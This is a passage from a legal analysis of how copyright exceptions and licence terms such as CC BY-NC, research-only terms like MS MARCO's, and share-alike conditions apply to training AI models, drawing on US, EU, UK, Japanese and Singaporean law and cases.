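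How far the ruling reaches beyond Ross is disputed. Mills takes the court to have held that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging, a rule that would cover most professional writing. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) also expects the reasoning to hurt chatbot makers. The facts support a narrower reading. Ross wanted to replace the product it had copied from, and according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had marketed its tool as a cheaper substitute for Westlaw. Like Ross's tool, a sentence-embedding model such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 finds text and writes none, but it does not replace the question-and-answer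 sites that supplied much of its training data.

The ruling also matters for a corpus's annotations. Nobody owns the text of American court opinions, but the Third Circuit held that copyright protects the headnotes that summarise them. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises this holding, citing the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. An editor whose headnote stays close to the judge's own sentence has little room for originality. Under the ruling, though, a developer who uses public-domain text with expert summaries should check the terms that cover the summaries.

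No appeals court has ruled in the California cases. Anthropic settled *Bartz*. In June 2026 the *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked Judge Chhabria for permission to appeal, arguing that judges had already given different answers, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* emphasises that both 2025 California decisions depended on the evidence before the judge, so neither settles the question for another model or another set of books.

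The next ruling may come from a federal court in New York, where OpenAI and its co-defendants have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the combined copyright cases against them without a trial. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, arguing that training is not transformative, that a robust licensing market exists and that knowing use of pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. The licensing argument is stronger in New York than it was in California. In 1994 the federal appeal court in New York, in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, counted lost licence fees against a company that photocopied journal articles, because publishers already had a working system for selling permission to copy.

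### The European Union: two exceptions for mining

EU law has specific copyright exceptions rather than a general fair use rule. Articles 3 and 4 of the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market cover text and data mining, which the directive defines as any automated analysis of digital text or data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Both articles apply to copyright and to the database right.

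| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, including companies |
| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| Access | Lawful access to the work | Lawfully accessible works |
| Can the rights holder opt out? | No | Yes, by an express reservation |
| Keeping the copies | For research, including checking results, with appropriate security | As long as the mining requires |
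| Contract terms against mining | Unenforceable | Not overridden |

Which of these rules applies depends on the developer's status. A university qualifies as a research organisation. So does any other body whose main goal is scientific research, if it is non-profit, reinvests all its profits in research or has a public-interest mission recognised by the state. Neither qualifies if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Everyone else, including a company's research laboratory, has to use Article 4.

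The next condition is lawful access. Subscribers have lawful access to text behind a paywall, and everyone generally has lawful access to text that is open on the web. A pirated collection is not a safe source under either article. A company then has to check for a reservation of rights, which is a statement by the rights holder withholding the right to mine. The directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of an appropriate way to reserve rights in online text. If the company finds no reservation, it may copy the text but has to delete the copies once it no longer needs them for mining. Keeping a cleaned corpus for unspecified future models stretches this rule. A university may keep its copies so that others can verify the results.

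Both articles cover only copying and extraction, so a developer who publishes a cleaned version of the corpus still needs permission and must meet the conditions of the licence.

### Is training a form of mining?

European courts have not agreed on whether training needs permission. A German case addressed the question indirectly. It concerned LAION, a non-profit association that published a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to images, with descriptions. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which reproduces the court's announcement, LAION downloaded the images on an existing list in 2021, used software to check whether each one matched its description, and kept only the links and descriptions of those that did. One image was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke on a stock agency's site that forbade access by automated programs.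 Kneschke sued over the copy LAION made for the check.

The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled against Kneschke on 10 December 2025. It held that comparing an image with its description is already mining, so it did not matter whether the training that might follow was mining as well. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, the court also thought that excluding AI training from the exceptions would contradict the legislators' intent. It accepted LAION as a research organisation, even though companies can use the dataset too. This helps non-profit corpus makers, who usually can't stop companies from downloading what they publish.

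In November 2025 a regional court in Munich had taken a stricter view in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued over nine song lyrics. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, without web search, and got back much of the text. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judges concluded that the models contained reproductions of the lyrics, even though the text existed only as values spread over the model's parameters. They held that the mining exception covers copying to build a training set but not copying during training itself. They also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because such simple prompts had not provoked them.

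Mondaq's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement of Song Lyrics Memorised by ChatGPT* reports the court's reasoning that memorised lyrics no longer serve any analysis and simply remain in the model as a copy. This is persuasive for famous lyrics that a model can recite, but less so as a rule for all training, since a model that had learned only patterns from the same songs would contain no such copy. The appeal is pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

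The same Munich court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, against the American music generator Suno. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) describes it as the first European ruling that training done entirely outside the EU can create liability in Germany. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports that the judges applied US law to the copying in the United States and decided it was not fair use. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that this judgment isn't final either. If it stands, a company cannot count on avoiding European courts by training in America.

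*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot used its news articles, and the Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether training copies the articles and whether the mining exception allows it. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, urged the judges to be cautious because the facts were unclear. In an opinion published on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that the judges decline to answer the training questions. He reasoned that nothing showed Google had trained on these articles, and that training is in any case not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's special right covers.

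Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advises the court that the training question is inadmissible but discusses it anyway. He takes the view that training involves copying works, that the mining exception covers this copying, and that the EU's general limits on exceptions do not require a different result. He describes his views on such hypothetical questions as partly provisional. Most of the press coverage concerned another part of the opinion. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach copyright rules* (2026) led with his conclusion that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it fetches articles live to answer questions. The judges often follow an Advocate General but do not have to, and they have yet to rule. If they follow his advice on admissibility, they will leave the training question open.

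Germany's highest civil court may therefore be the one that gets an answer. It heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report, his lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the process a model example of mining. The presiding judge said the court would have to refer open questions about the directive to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg. A few days later, Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) reported that the judges were poised to do so. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date for the decision.

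### Does an NC label reserve the right to mine?

A company that relies on Article 4 has to decide whether "CC BY-NC" on a corpus is a reservation. A court may be strict about this, as in the LAION case, where a stock agency's website banned automated programs in ordinary English. The Hamburg appeal judges held that the ban had no effect because it did not mention mining by name and a machine in 2021 could not have recognised it as a ban on mining. The lower court had been more inclined to accept it, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* contrasts the lower court's position with that of an Amsterdam court, which treated a reservation as a signal for machines. The Hamburg appeal ruling is closer to the Amsterdam position. But it concerned the technology of 2021, and since language models can now read a website's terms, a similar notice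 written today might be valid.

The better argument is that an NC term does not reserve mining rights. The directive requires the rights holder to reserve that use expressly, and a label such as "cc-by-nc-4.0" does not mention mining. Clauses 2(a)(2) and 8(a) also keep the licence from limiting anything an exception allows, so it would be odd to read the same licence as switching an exception off. Creative Commons took this view in a 2021 statement on Article 4. The opposing argument is that the licensor has withheld commercial use and that the label is machine-readable when it appears in the metadata. No court mentioned here has ruled on the question, so a company that wants certainty should not rely on the Creative Commons view.

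It also matters who attached the label. The Hamburg judges accepted that the agency's reservation could in principle benefit Kneschke, because he had commissioned the agency to exploit his photograph. A corpus maker who has collected strangers' blog posts has no such authority, so its label could reserve only its own rights in the annotations and the database. A more common problem is that the corpus omits a valid reservation. A blogger may have put one in robots.txt, the file that holds a website's instructions to automated visitors, but that file stays on the website when someone copies the post into a corpus, so a careful company checks the original sites. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations.

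### The United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore

In the UK, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets anyone with lawful access copy a work for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. Contract terms cannot remove this right. Commercial analysis has no exception of its own. In December 2024 the government consulted on an EU-style rule with an opt-out, which many in the creative industries opposed. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (November 2025), the High Court held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy, because they did not store Getty's pictures. Getty, which lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK, had dropped its claim about the training itself. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal. For now the ruling helps companies that train abroad and bring the model to the UK, at least if the model stores none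 of the works it was trained on.

Japan has one of the broadest exceptions. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows any use of a work, commercial or not, that does not aim at "enjoying" the thoughts or feelings it expresses, and it lists data analysis as an example. The statute has no opt-out. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, and the government's guidance gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. It may also not apply if a developer trains a model specifically to reproduce the expression in someone's works, because enjoyment is then one of the purposes.

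Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", which expressly includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. Companies may rely on this exception, but they need lawful access, may not knowingly work from infringing copies, and may share the copies only to verify results or for joint research. Section 187 voids contract terms that exclude this use.

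### Why a contract may bind anyway

A copyright exception can protect a developer against a claim of infringement, but it does not automatically protect against a claim of breach of contract. Some corpus sites make users create an account or tick a box beside terms such as "I will use this data for research only". A user who does so has probably made a contract, and the other party can enforce it without owning any copyright in the text.

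American courts have disagreed about whether a contract can restrict the use of material when the party enforcing it owns no copyright in that material. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), ProCD had compiled the listings from more than 3,000 telephone directories and sold a cheap consumer edition on terms that allowed only non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and offered the listings online for a fee. The judges assumed that copyright did not protect the listings, which were facts, but they enforced the non-commercial term. The federal appeal court in New York went the other way in 2022, when the lyrics website Genius sued Google for breaching terms that forbade visitors to copy its transcriptions commercially. The court held that federal copyright law displaced the claim, since Genius was trying to enforce by contract what amounted to a copyright it didn't own. The risk for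 an American company that has ticked a "research only" box therefore depends partly on where the corpus maker sues.

In the EU, Article 7 of the 2019 directive makes contract terms unenforceable if they conflict with Article 3, but does not mention Article 4. A university with lawful access that mines for research can therefore ignore a "no mining" clause it accepted on download, but a company cannot. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the Database Directive's limits on contracts do not apply to a database that neither copyright nor the database right protects. The owner of such a database can therefore restrict its users by contract more freely than the owner of a protected one.

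Someone who gets the corpus from a mirror site has usually not agreed to any contract. Terms in a footer that nobody had to accept are also much harder to enforce than terms accepted by ticking a box. Creative Commons licences contain clauses that leave uses covered by copyright exceptions unrestricted, and these apply even if a court treats the licence as a contract. Home-made research-only terms rarely contain anything similar, so a corpus offered under them behind a registration form can restrict a company more tightly than one under CC BY-NC.

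### One CC BY-NC corpus, three places, two users

Suppose a German university compiles 200,000 recent blog posts that their authors published under CC BY-NC 4.0. It adds topic labels and puts the corpus online under the same licence, without requiring registration. A company wants to train a commercial chatbot on the corpus, and another university wants to train a model on it for a research paper. Neither will republish the posts.

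| Training in | Company | University |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use: a good argument, not settled | Licence permits it; fair use as a second ground |
| European Union | Article 4, if there is no valid reservation and training counts as mining | Article 3, or the licence |
| Japan | Article 30-4, unless the harm to the owners is unreasonable | Article 30-4, or the licence |

The university faces little legal difficulty anywhere. The NC licence probably permits training for a paper with no commercial purpose, and if a company's sponsorship put that in doubt, the university could still rely on the exceptions. In the EU it would also have the strongest position in the table, because no reservation or contract term could stop it.

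The reasoning about purpose in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* favours the company in the United States, as does the fact that the posts came from their authors and not from a pirate site. Its case is weakest on market harm, although bloggers who give their posts away may struggle to prove any. But if the German university sells commercial licences to the corpus, the company has avoided paying for one, at least for the labels and whatever else the university owns, and it becomes harder to argue that the reasoning in *Ross* doesn't apply.

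The same price list would hurt the company in Japan, because the case would then resemble the government's example of a database on sale for analysis. In the EU, the price list alone would make little difference. The company should check the original blogs for reservations and delete its copies when the training no longer needs them. It should also accept the risk that a Munich judge might reject Article 4 for the training step, although Szpunar would allow it. If none of these exceptions applied, the company would have to follow the NC condition from the first download.

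If users must register and tick a box agreeing to research use only, a university in the EU can still mine the corpus for research, but a company there cannot, in practice, rely on Article 4. In the US, a company faces the conflict between *ProCD* and the Genius case. In Japan, it is unsettled how such a promise affects Article 30-4.

Releasing the chatbot carries a further risk, whichever of the three places the company trained it in. If it can recite a blogger's posts, a German court that followed the Munich reasoning would find that the model contains copies of them, and no mining exception would cover distributing those copies. The company would then need the blogger's permission, because the licence on the posts allows only non-commercial sharing.

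## Non-commercial and research-only terms

If no copyright exception covers the copying, the company in the blog-post example has to follow CC BY-NC 4.0, and whether the licence allows its plans depends on what "non-commercial" means. Other corpora use their own similar wording, such as "for non-commercial research purposes only", which permits less than CC BY-NC 4.0 and is less detailed.

### The definition

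Clause 1(i) of the licence, in SPDX's copy, defines non-commercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This wording has barely changed over the years. Creative Commons' guide to the term, *NonCommercial interpretation*, records one edit in version 4.0, which removed the word "private" before "monetary compensation", and explains that the edit did not alter the meaning. Court rulings on older versions are therefore still useful.

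According to Creative Commons, the definition concerns the use and neither admits nor excludes any class of user as such. A company may use the blog posts for a non-commercial purpose, and a university that sells something made from them breaches the licence. Non-profits can probably do more with NC material than companies can, but Creative Commons rejects the reading that every use by a company is commercial. The definition includes the word "primarily" because no activity is completely separate from commerce, so only the main purpose counts.

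Creative Commons deliberately did not list permitted uses in its definition of non-commercial. The definition's only example is file-sharing, where swapping the licensed material for other copyrighted material is non-commercial if nobody pays. Two laboratories could therefore trade an NC corpus for another corpus without breaching the condition, but each could still use the one it received only for non-commercial purposes.

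In a 2009 survey for Creative Commons, 87% of creators and 85% of users said its definition of non-commercial use was the same as their own or compatible with it. People agree less about actual cases. On a scale from 1 (definitely non-commercial) to 100 (definitely commercial), respondents in the same study rated the activities of government bodies at 65 to 75.

According to Creative Commons, an explanatory note that a dataset maker adds, such as "no use by companies", does not become part of the licence and could bind users only as a separate agreement. Makers can allow more than the licence does by selling commercial licences alongside the free NC one, and a company can ask for one. This works for a corpus with a single owner, but is hardly practical for 200,000 posts by thousands of bloggers.

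### What courts have decided

Only a few courts have interpreted the NC condition. Two American rulings both involve Great Minds, a non-profit publisher. It sells a school mathematics course, Eureka Math, in print and also releases it free under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. School districts took the files to FedEx Office shops, which copied them for a fee. Great Minds demanded royalties from FedEx Office and sued it in 2016.

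*Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Services, Inc* (2018) concerned FedEx's copying of licensed material for schools. Both sides accepted that the schools' use was non-commercial, and FedEx conceded that its copying service was commercial, so the Second Circuit, a federal appeal court in New York, only had to decide whose purpose counted. Great Minds argued that FedEx had become a licensee in its own right, because everyone who receives the material is automatically offered the licence. The judges replied that every teacher who photocopied a worksheet for work would then be a separate licensee too. They held that a licensee may use a contractor unless the licence clearly provides otherwise, so the schools' purpose decided the case.

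Great Minds sued again in California, against Office Depot. This time it stressed that Office Depot had actively solicited the schools' printing business, according to Creative Commons' *Great Minds v Office Depot*. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *Great Minds v. Office Depot, Inc* (2019). Creative Commons' *U.S. Appellate Court Enforces CC’s Interpretation of NonCommercial* reports that the court refused a rehearing in February 2020.

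These rulings help a university that rents servers from a commercial cloud provider to train on BY-NC text. The provider charges for copying the text, but it does so at the university's direction and for the university's purpose. A provider that kept the text to improve its own models would be acting for itself and would need its own permission.

The Second Circuit also noted that FedEx sold a copying service, not ready-made copies of the course. This distinction works against a company that trains a model on NC text and sells schools access to the model. The schools may have a non-commercial purpose, but they did not direct the training, and the company is selling a finished product.

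In the third case, from Germany, a photographer had put a picture on Flickr under CC BY-NC 2.0, and the public broadcaster Deutschlandradio used it to illustrate an article on its website. The lower court held that only purely private use is non-commercial, which would also have ruled out most university research. In OLG Köln (2014), the higher regional court in Cologne rejected that reading. Raab (2015), in *OLG Köln rules that publication of photo on Deutschlandradio website*, summarises the ruling as holding that a broadcaster does not act commercially if it only uses a picture to illustrate an article.

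The judges agreed that the specific use matters, so Deutschlandradio's non-profit status did not settle the question. They could not determine from the licence text, a Creative Commons brochure or the 2009 survey whether a website that the public pays for through a compulsory broadcasting fee was commercial. German law treats a standard licence as pre-written contract terms and resolves doubts against the party that relies on them, here the photographer. Deutschlandradio could therefore use the picture, at least as long as it gained no direct financial advantage.

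The photographer won anyway, because Deutschlandradio had cropped his name out of the picture and had not mentioned that it was showing an excerpt. The court barred further publication and awarded him €482.13 towards his lawyers' costs, but no licence fee.

For AI developers in Germany, the case suggests that courts will interpret unclear terms in favour of a university or public body. A company could invoke the same rule, but it would first have to find a real ambiguity in the terms. The brochure that the Cologne judges consulted described using a picture on a company's website as quite clearly commercial, even if visitors pay nothing.

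None of the three courts had to decide whether a company's research is commercial, or whether the condition applies to a trained model. In the American cases, the parties had already agreed on which copying was commercial.

### From an experiment to a free product

Suppose the company's engineers train a small model on the blog posts to see if it improves their chatbot, and delete it a week later. The licence does not allow this, even though nobody has paid anything and the text never left the company's servers, because the engineers made the copies to get a better product, which is commercial advantage.

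The answer is less clear if the same engineers train a model for a conference paper on how bloggers use dialect, with no product planned. The company can point out that the definition depends on the use and that its main purpose was research. The bloggers can reply that a company pays for research because it expects to benefit, if only by attracting staff and customers. The general argument would probably matter less than evidence of whose budget paid for the project, whether the product team received the results, and whether the company published them.

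A university that trains a model for a research paper is within the licence. It can then publish the weights without permission unless they contain some of the bloggers' wording, in which case it is sharing the posts and has to do so non-commercially. Releasing the weights for research use only would meet that condition, but many universities prefer a permissive licence such as Apache-2.0, which allows commercial use.

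The university makes no money from that invitation, so its primary purpose may still be research. However, according to the brochure in the Cologne case, NC pictures cannot go on Wikipedia because others distribute Wikipedia's content commercially. By the same logic, a university could not release weights that contain NC text under a licence that allows sale. The OLG Köln judges mentioned the Wikipedia example only as evidence of how people understand the term, and no court has applied it to a model. In any case, the Apache label could not remove the bloggers' condition from their text, since the university does not own that text.

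A company that trains on the posts and charges for the chatbot is plainly in breach. Charging only enough to cover running costs would not help, because the Cologne judges read the brochure as counting such a fee as monetary compensation. On that reading, a non-profit service can still be commercial, so a university that charges users for access to its model also takes some risk. It could answer that the fee is incidental to its research, and the word "primarily" gives that argument some support.

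The company has the same problem if it gives the chatbot away, because the definition covers commercial advantage as well as payment. A free chatbot may lead users to a paid version, carry advertising or make the company better known. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, lists first-mover advantage, brand recognition and network effects among the things that makers of open models compete for. A free release by a company that sells cloud services or paid models is therefore probably commercial, while a free app that volunteers build and run without advertising is not.

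A user's purpose can also change. If researchers leave the university to found a start-up and take the corpus with them, their earlier training stays non-commercial, but any new copy they make for the start-up needs new permission. Whether they may take the weights depends on whether the non-commercial condition applies to a trained model.

### Does the condition follow the model?

Under the cautious approach that Creative Commons describes in its primer on AI training, every stage from copying the data to sharing the model must be non-commercial. A university can train and publish a model if it does neither for gain. A company that did the training itself would fail this condition as soon as it copied the data. Selling the model would also fail it, even if the project began as research.

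The primer does not expressly address a third party that downloads the university's weights and builds a product on them. A company that follows the spirit of the guidance would not use such a model.

The argument for letting the company use the weights is that the licence's non-commercial condition applies only to copying, sharing and adapting the posts. If the weights contain no protected wording from the posts, they are neither a copy nor an adaptation of them, so the condition does not apply when the company downloads and runs the weights. On this argument, any breach happened earlier, when somebody copied the posts, and that person is responsible for it.

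Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief* (2026) supports the factual part of this argument, explaining that developers do not generally design models to store expressive content. It adds that models may memorise some anyway. If they do, the argument fails for the memorised passages, as the Munich ruling on song lyrics shows. Testing a large model for passages from the blog posts would reduce the risk but not remove it.

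If nothing of the posts survives in a model's weights, the argument seems right, at least under copyright. But it only helps someone other than the trainer, because a company that copied the posts itself cannot excuse the copying on that ground.

It also depends on the university having trained the model for its own purposes. In *Great Minds*, a commercial copy shop could act for a non-commercial school because the school's purpose counted. By the same reasoning, a university that trains a model for a company that commissioned it would presumably be making commercial copies. No court has tested that yet. The TechnoLlama blog post *Creative Commons and AI training* says the relation between licences such as BY-NC-SA and AI training has had less attention than it deserves.

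### Research-only terms: MS MARCO

MS MARCO is a group of datasets that Microsoft built from real questions people asked on Bing. The first release, in 2016, had 100,000 questions with human-written answers. Microsoft later expanded it to a million questions and added 8.8 million passages for training and testing search systems. Many models that turn text into numbers, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, were trained partly on MS MARCO.

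According to Microsoft's *MS MARCO*, the datasets are "intended for non-commercial research purposes only". Microsoft offers them free "without extending any license or other intellectual property rights" and warns that it may not own the rights in the documents. The terms differ from the NC licence on most points that matter to a developer:

| | CC BY-NC 4.0 | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright permission | Express and irrevocable | Microsoft extends no licence |
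| Permitted purpose | Any non-commercial purpose | Non-commercial research |
| Definition of "non-commercial" | Yes | No |
| Uses that a copyright exception covers | Expressly unaffected | Not mentioned |
| Passing on the data | Allowed non-commercially, with credit | Not mentioned |
| Trained models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, except for a remark about "research outputs" |

Read strictly, MS MARCO's research-only terms give nobody a copyright licence, not even universities. Microsoft invites researchers to download the data, so a court would probably infer permission to copy whatever Microsoft owns, but Microsoft cannot give permission for web pages that belong to others. A university that trains on MS MARCO therefore relies on a copyright exception for most of the text. This makes MS MARCO riskier than the blog posts, even for researchers, because a university that trains on the blog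 posts has the bloggers' own permission.

MS MARCO's terms also allow fewer uses than a BY-NC licence. A hobbyist who trains a search tool for a private recipe collection is acting non-commercially and could use a BY-NC corpus, but MS MARCO's terms do not cover this use because it is not research in any ordinary sense.

The two also differ in how they bind people who need no permission. A company whose copying is fair use can disregard the NC condition, because the licence provides for that. Microsoft's terms have no such clause, and Microsoft adds in the dataset's repository that anyone who uses the data automatically agrees to the terms. This is a weak attempt to form a contract, since nobody has to tick a box or sign anything. A company relying on fair use could still face a claim for breach, however.

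Microsoft's terms are vague about models. Microsoft advises anyone with questions about using the data "or any research outputs in your products or services" to undertake an independent legal review. This gives no permission, so it is safer to treat the question as unanswered than to read the advice as a hint that research outputs can be used in products.

### Permissive models built on MS MARCO

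Developers have asked many times whether a dataset's non-commercial terms also apply to models trained on it. In a Hugging Face thread titled *Are any of your pretrained models available for commercial use?*, a user understood MS MARCO's terms to rule out commercial use of any model trained on it, which would include most of the models on the Sentence Transformers site.

In *The model has apache-2.0 license tag*, another user, TheBurgmaster, quoted Microsoft's terms to the maker of a different Apache-labelled model. The maker replied that, if so, commercial use was probably not allowed and the label would have to change. In *Regarding commercial use of this model*, MinoTetsuya asked the same question about E5, a model family that Microsoft's own researchers released under the MIT licence. In *Fine tuning on MS MARCO*, csung asked it about an embedding model from Nomic. Neither thread contains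 an answer.

The maker who offered to change the label may have conceded too much. An Apache licence on weights covers the maker's own rights in them, and it can be valid even if the training broke someone else's terms. A university laboratory that trained for research kept to Microsoft's terms, which do not require it to restrict the model afterwards. A company that trained a search model to sell went beyond those terms, unless an exception covered the copying and no contract bound it.

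The customer who later downloads the weights is in a stronger position than either, because it has not copied MS MARCO and has probably made no contract with Microsoft. Embedding models also produce numbers instead of sentences, so they cannot reproduce a passage for a user, and a copyright owner would struggle to show that the weights contain one. A court might still treat the weights as an adaptation.

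E5 slightly strengthens the customer's case. Microsoft trained it on MS MARCO and published it under the MIT licence, so it would be awkward for Microsoft to argue that no model trained on that dataset may ever be used commercially. The release does not prove that others may do the same, because Microsoft needs no permission from itself. The owners of the web pages in MS MARCO could also still object to commercial use. A company that wants to avoid the question can choose a model trained without MS MARCO.

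### Academic training as a route to commercial use

In 2022 the technology writer Andy Baio attacked the practice of companies leaving data collection and training to non-commercial bodies, calling it "data laundering". In the passage quoted in Nieman Lab's *AI Data Laundering* (2022), he argues that this lets companies avoid accountability, and possibly liability, because infringement is harder to establish in a non-commercial setting. A second excerpt says that the result often gets an open-source licence that allows commercial use. His concern is who does the copying, which is a separate problem from the loss of licence labels.

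The criticism clearly applies to NC text. For example, a blogger might choose BY-NC because she is happy for students to use her posts but wants companies to ask first. A university trains a model on the posts, as she intended, and publishes the weights under Apache-2.0. A company then builds a paid chatbot on those weights. Without anyone having to ask her, the company gets most of what it would have got from training on the posts itself.

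Defenders of open models can answer that a writer has lost no right that copyright gave her. On this view, if the weights contain her sentences, a company using them needs her permission, however it obtained the weights. If they contain only patterns, she never had the right to control those. Creative Commons acknowledges this limit in its September 2026 guidance, where it advises that the only guarantee against AI use is not to share the work at all. Its planned alternative, CC Signals, would let people state preferences about AI use alongside the licence.

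Open models also help research by letting scientists repeat experiments on a system that does not change and study how it works inside, as Atkinson, a critic of open-model makers, accepts. Barring all later commercial use would not remove those benefits, but it would discourage some releases.

This answer covers the model's weights but not the full copies of every post that were made to train it. If training needs permission, the company could not lawfully have made those copies itself, but it benefits from them because a university could. The same happens where the law makes an exception only for non-commercial research, as in the UK. The reply is therefore a good defence against a copyright claim, but it doesn't adequately address the complaint that the NC condition no longer does what the blogger chose it for.

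Atkinson was in-house counsel at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models and data, until January 2025. He argues that openness should not excuse copyright infringement or breach of contract, and that people wrongly equate open-source release with scientific research. He proposes new law that would protect only genuine non-commercial research that meets strict criteria. Under current licences, the connection between the university and the company matters more than whether the model is open. If the company paid for the training, chose the data or had the weights before anyone else, the bloggers can argue that the project was commercial from the first download. That argument has little support if the company found the weights on Hugging Face two years later.

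### Uses and terms

The table assumes that copying text for training requires permission and that whoever set the terms owns the text. The second assumption is often false for MS MARCO, so "allowed" in the last column means only that Microsoft's terms permit the use. "Disputed" marks uses where the wording can be read either way and no court has settled the question.

| Use | CC BY-NC 4.0 | MS MARCO terms |
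|---|---|---|
| A university trains a model for a research paper | Allowed | Allowed |
| The university rents a commercial cloud service to do so | Allowed | Allowed |
| The university publishes the weights for non-commercial research | Allowed | Disputed |
| The university publishes the weights under Apache-2.0 | Disputed | Disputed |
| A hobbyist trains a tool for private use | Allowed | Not allowed |
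| A company trains a model for a paper, with no product in view | Disputed | Disputed |
| A company trains a model internally to improve a product | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| A company trains a model and sells access to it | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| A company trains a model and gives it away to win customers | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| A company pays a university to train a model for its product | Not allowed | Not allowed |
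| A company deploys weights that a university trained independently | Disputed; allowed if the weights contain no protected text | Disputed |

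## Share-alike, attribution and no-derivatives terms

Unlike the non-commercial condition, the credit (BY), share-alike (SA) and no-derivatives (ND) conditions apply only when someone shares the text or an adaptation of it with the public. Creative Commons' *ShareAlike interpretation* gives the example of an office that translates a BY-SA text for its own use. The office can keep the translation under any terms until it publishes it.

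Anyone who publishes an adaptation of a BY-SA text must license it under BY-SA or a compatible licence, and an ND licence forbids publishing adaptations. How these terms affect a developer therefore depends mostly on whether the datasets, model weights or chatbot answers it publishes are adapted material.

### What counts as adapted material

The Creative Commons licence BY-NC-SA 4.0 defines adapted material the same way as BY-SA 4.0. The material must be subject to copyright or a similar right, derive from the licensed text, and translate, alter or otherwise modify that text in a way that needs the licensor's permission. A Swedish translation of a Wikipedia article qualifies, but a table of dates from the article doesn't, because nobody needs permission to take facts.

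Under clause 2(a)(4), technical changes needed to use the text in another format do not create adapted material, so turning web pages into plain text should not either.

Share-alike is harder to apply to changes made by a machine. Suppose a developer runs a million BY-SA articles through a translation program and publishes the result. The program's contribution probably isn't protected by copyright, so the developer might argue that the translations aren't "subject to copyright" and that share-alike doesn't apply. Szkalej and Senftleben (2024), in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, a report from the Institute for Information Law (IViR) in Amsterdam, read the definition differently. They cite *Deckmyn*, in which the EU Court of Justice held that a parody need not be original in its own right, and argue that it is enough for the first author's protected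 choices to still show through.

The developer's argument would also backfire. The licence permits people to share the licensed text and adapted material, so it would not permit them to share a translation that was neither.

The definition of adapted material covers only changes that need permission, so it also depends on copyright exceptions. Szkalej and Senftleben point out that the same work can be adapted material in one country and not in another.

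### Are model weights an adaptation?

Szkalej and Senftleben divide the development of a model into five stages: collecting the text, preparing it, annotating it, training on it, and keeping the finished model. The first four usually involve copying the text, at least into a computer's memory. They see the finished model as numbers derived from the text, which normally contain none of its protected wording. If so, copyright in the text does not extend to the model, and Szkalej and Senftleben conclude that in most cases the share-alike terms do not carry over to it.

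Szkalej and Senftleben's main qualification concerns memorisation. The EU Court of Justice has held that an extract of eleven words can count as a copy if it reflects the author's own creative choices, so a model may contain a protected part of an article even if it cannot reproduce all of it. A Munich court has found copies of song lyrics in OpenAI's models. Authors will find such copying difficult to prove without access to the training data, but Szkalej and Senftleben think a judge might require the developer to prove that the model contains no such copy. That would be hardest for famous works, because web crawlers collect them many times.

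The licence text does not appear to require a developer to license a whole model under BY-SA because it contains a BY-SA paragraph. A paragraph stored word for word is the licensed text itself and not an adaptation, so a developer who published the weights would have to credit that paragraph and link to its licence. If the model stored an altered version, the developer would have to offer at least that part under BY-SA. It is unclear how a court would apply this to weights, since nobody can neatly separate the numbers that hold one paragraph from the rest. The Munich ruling does not settle this, because it concerned infringement and not share-alike.

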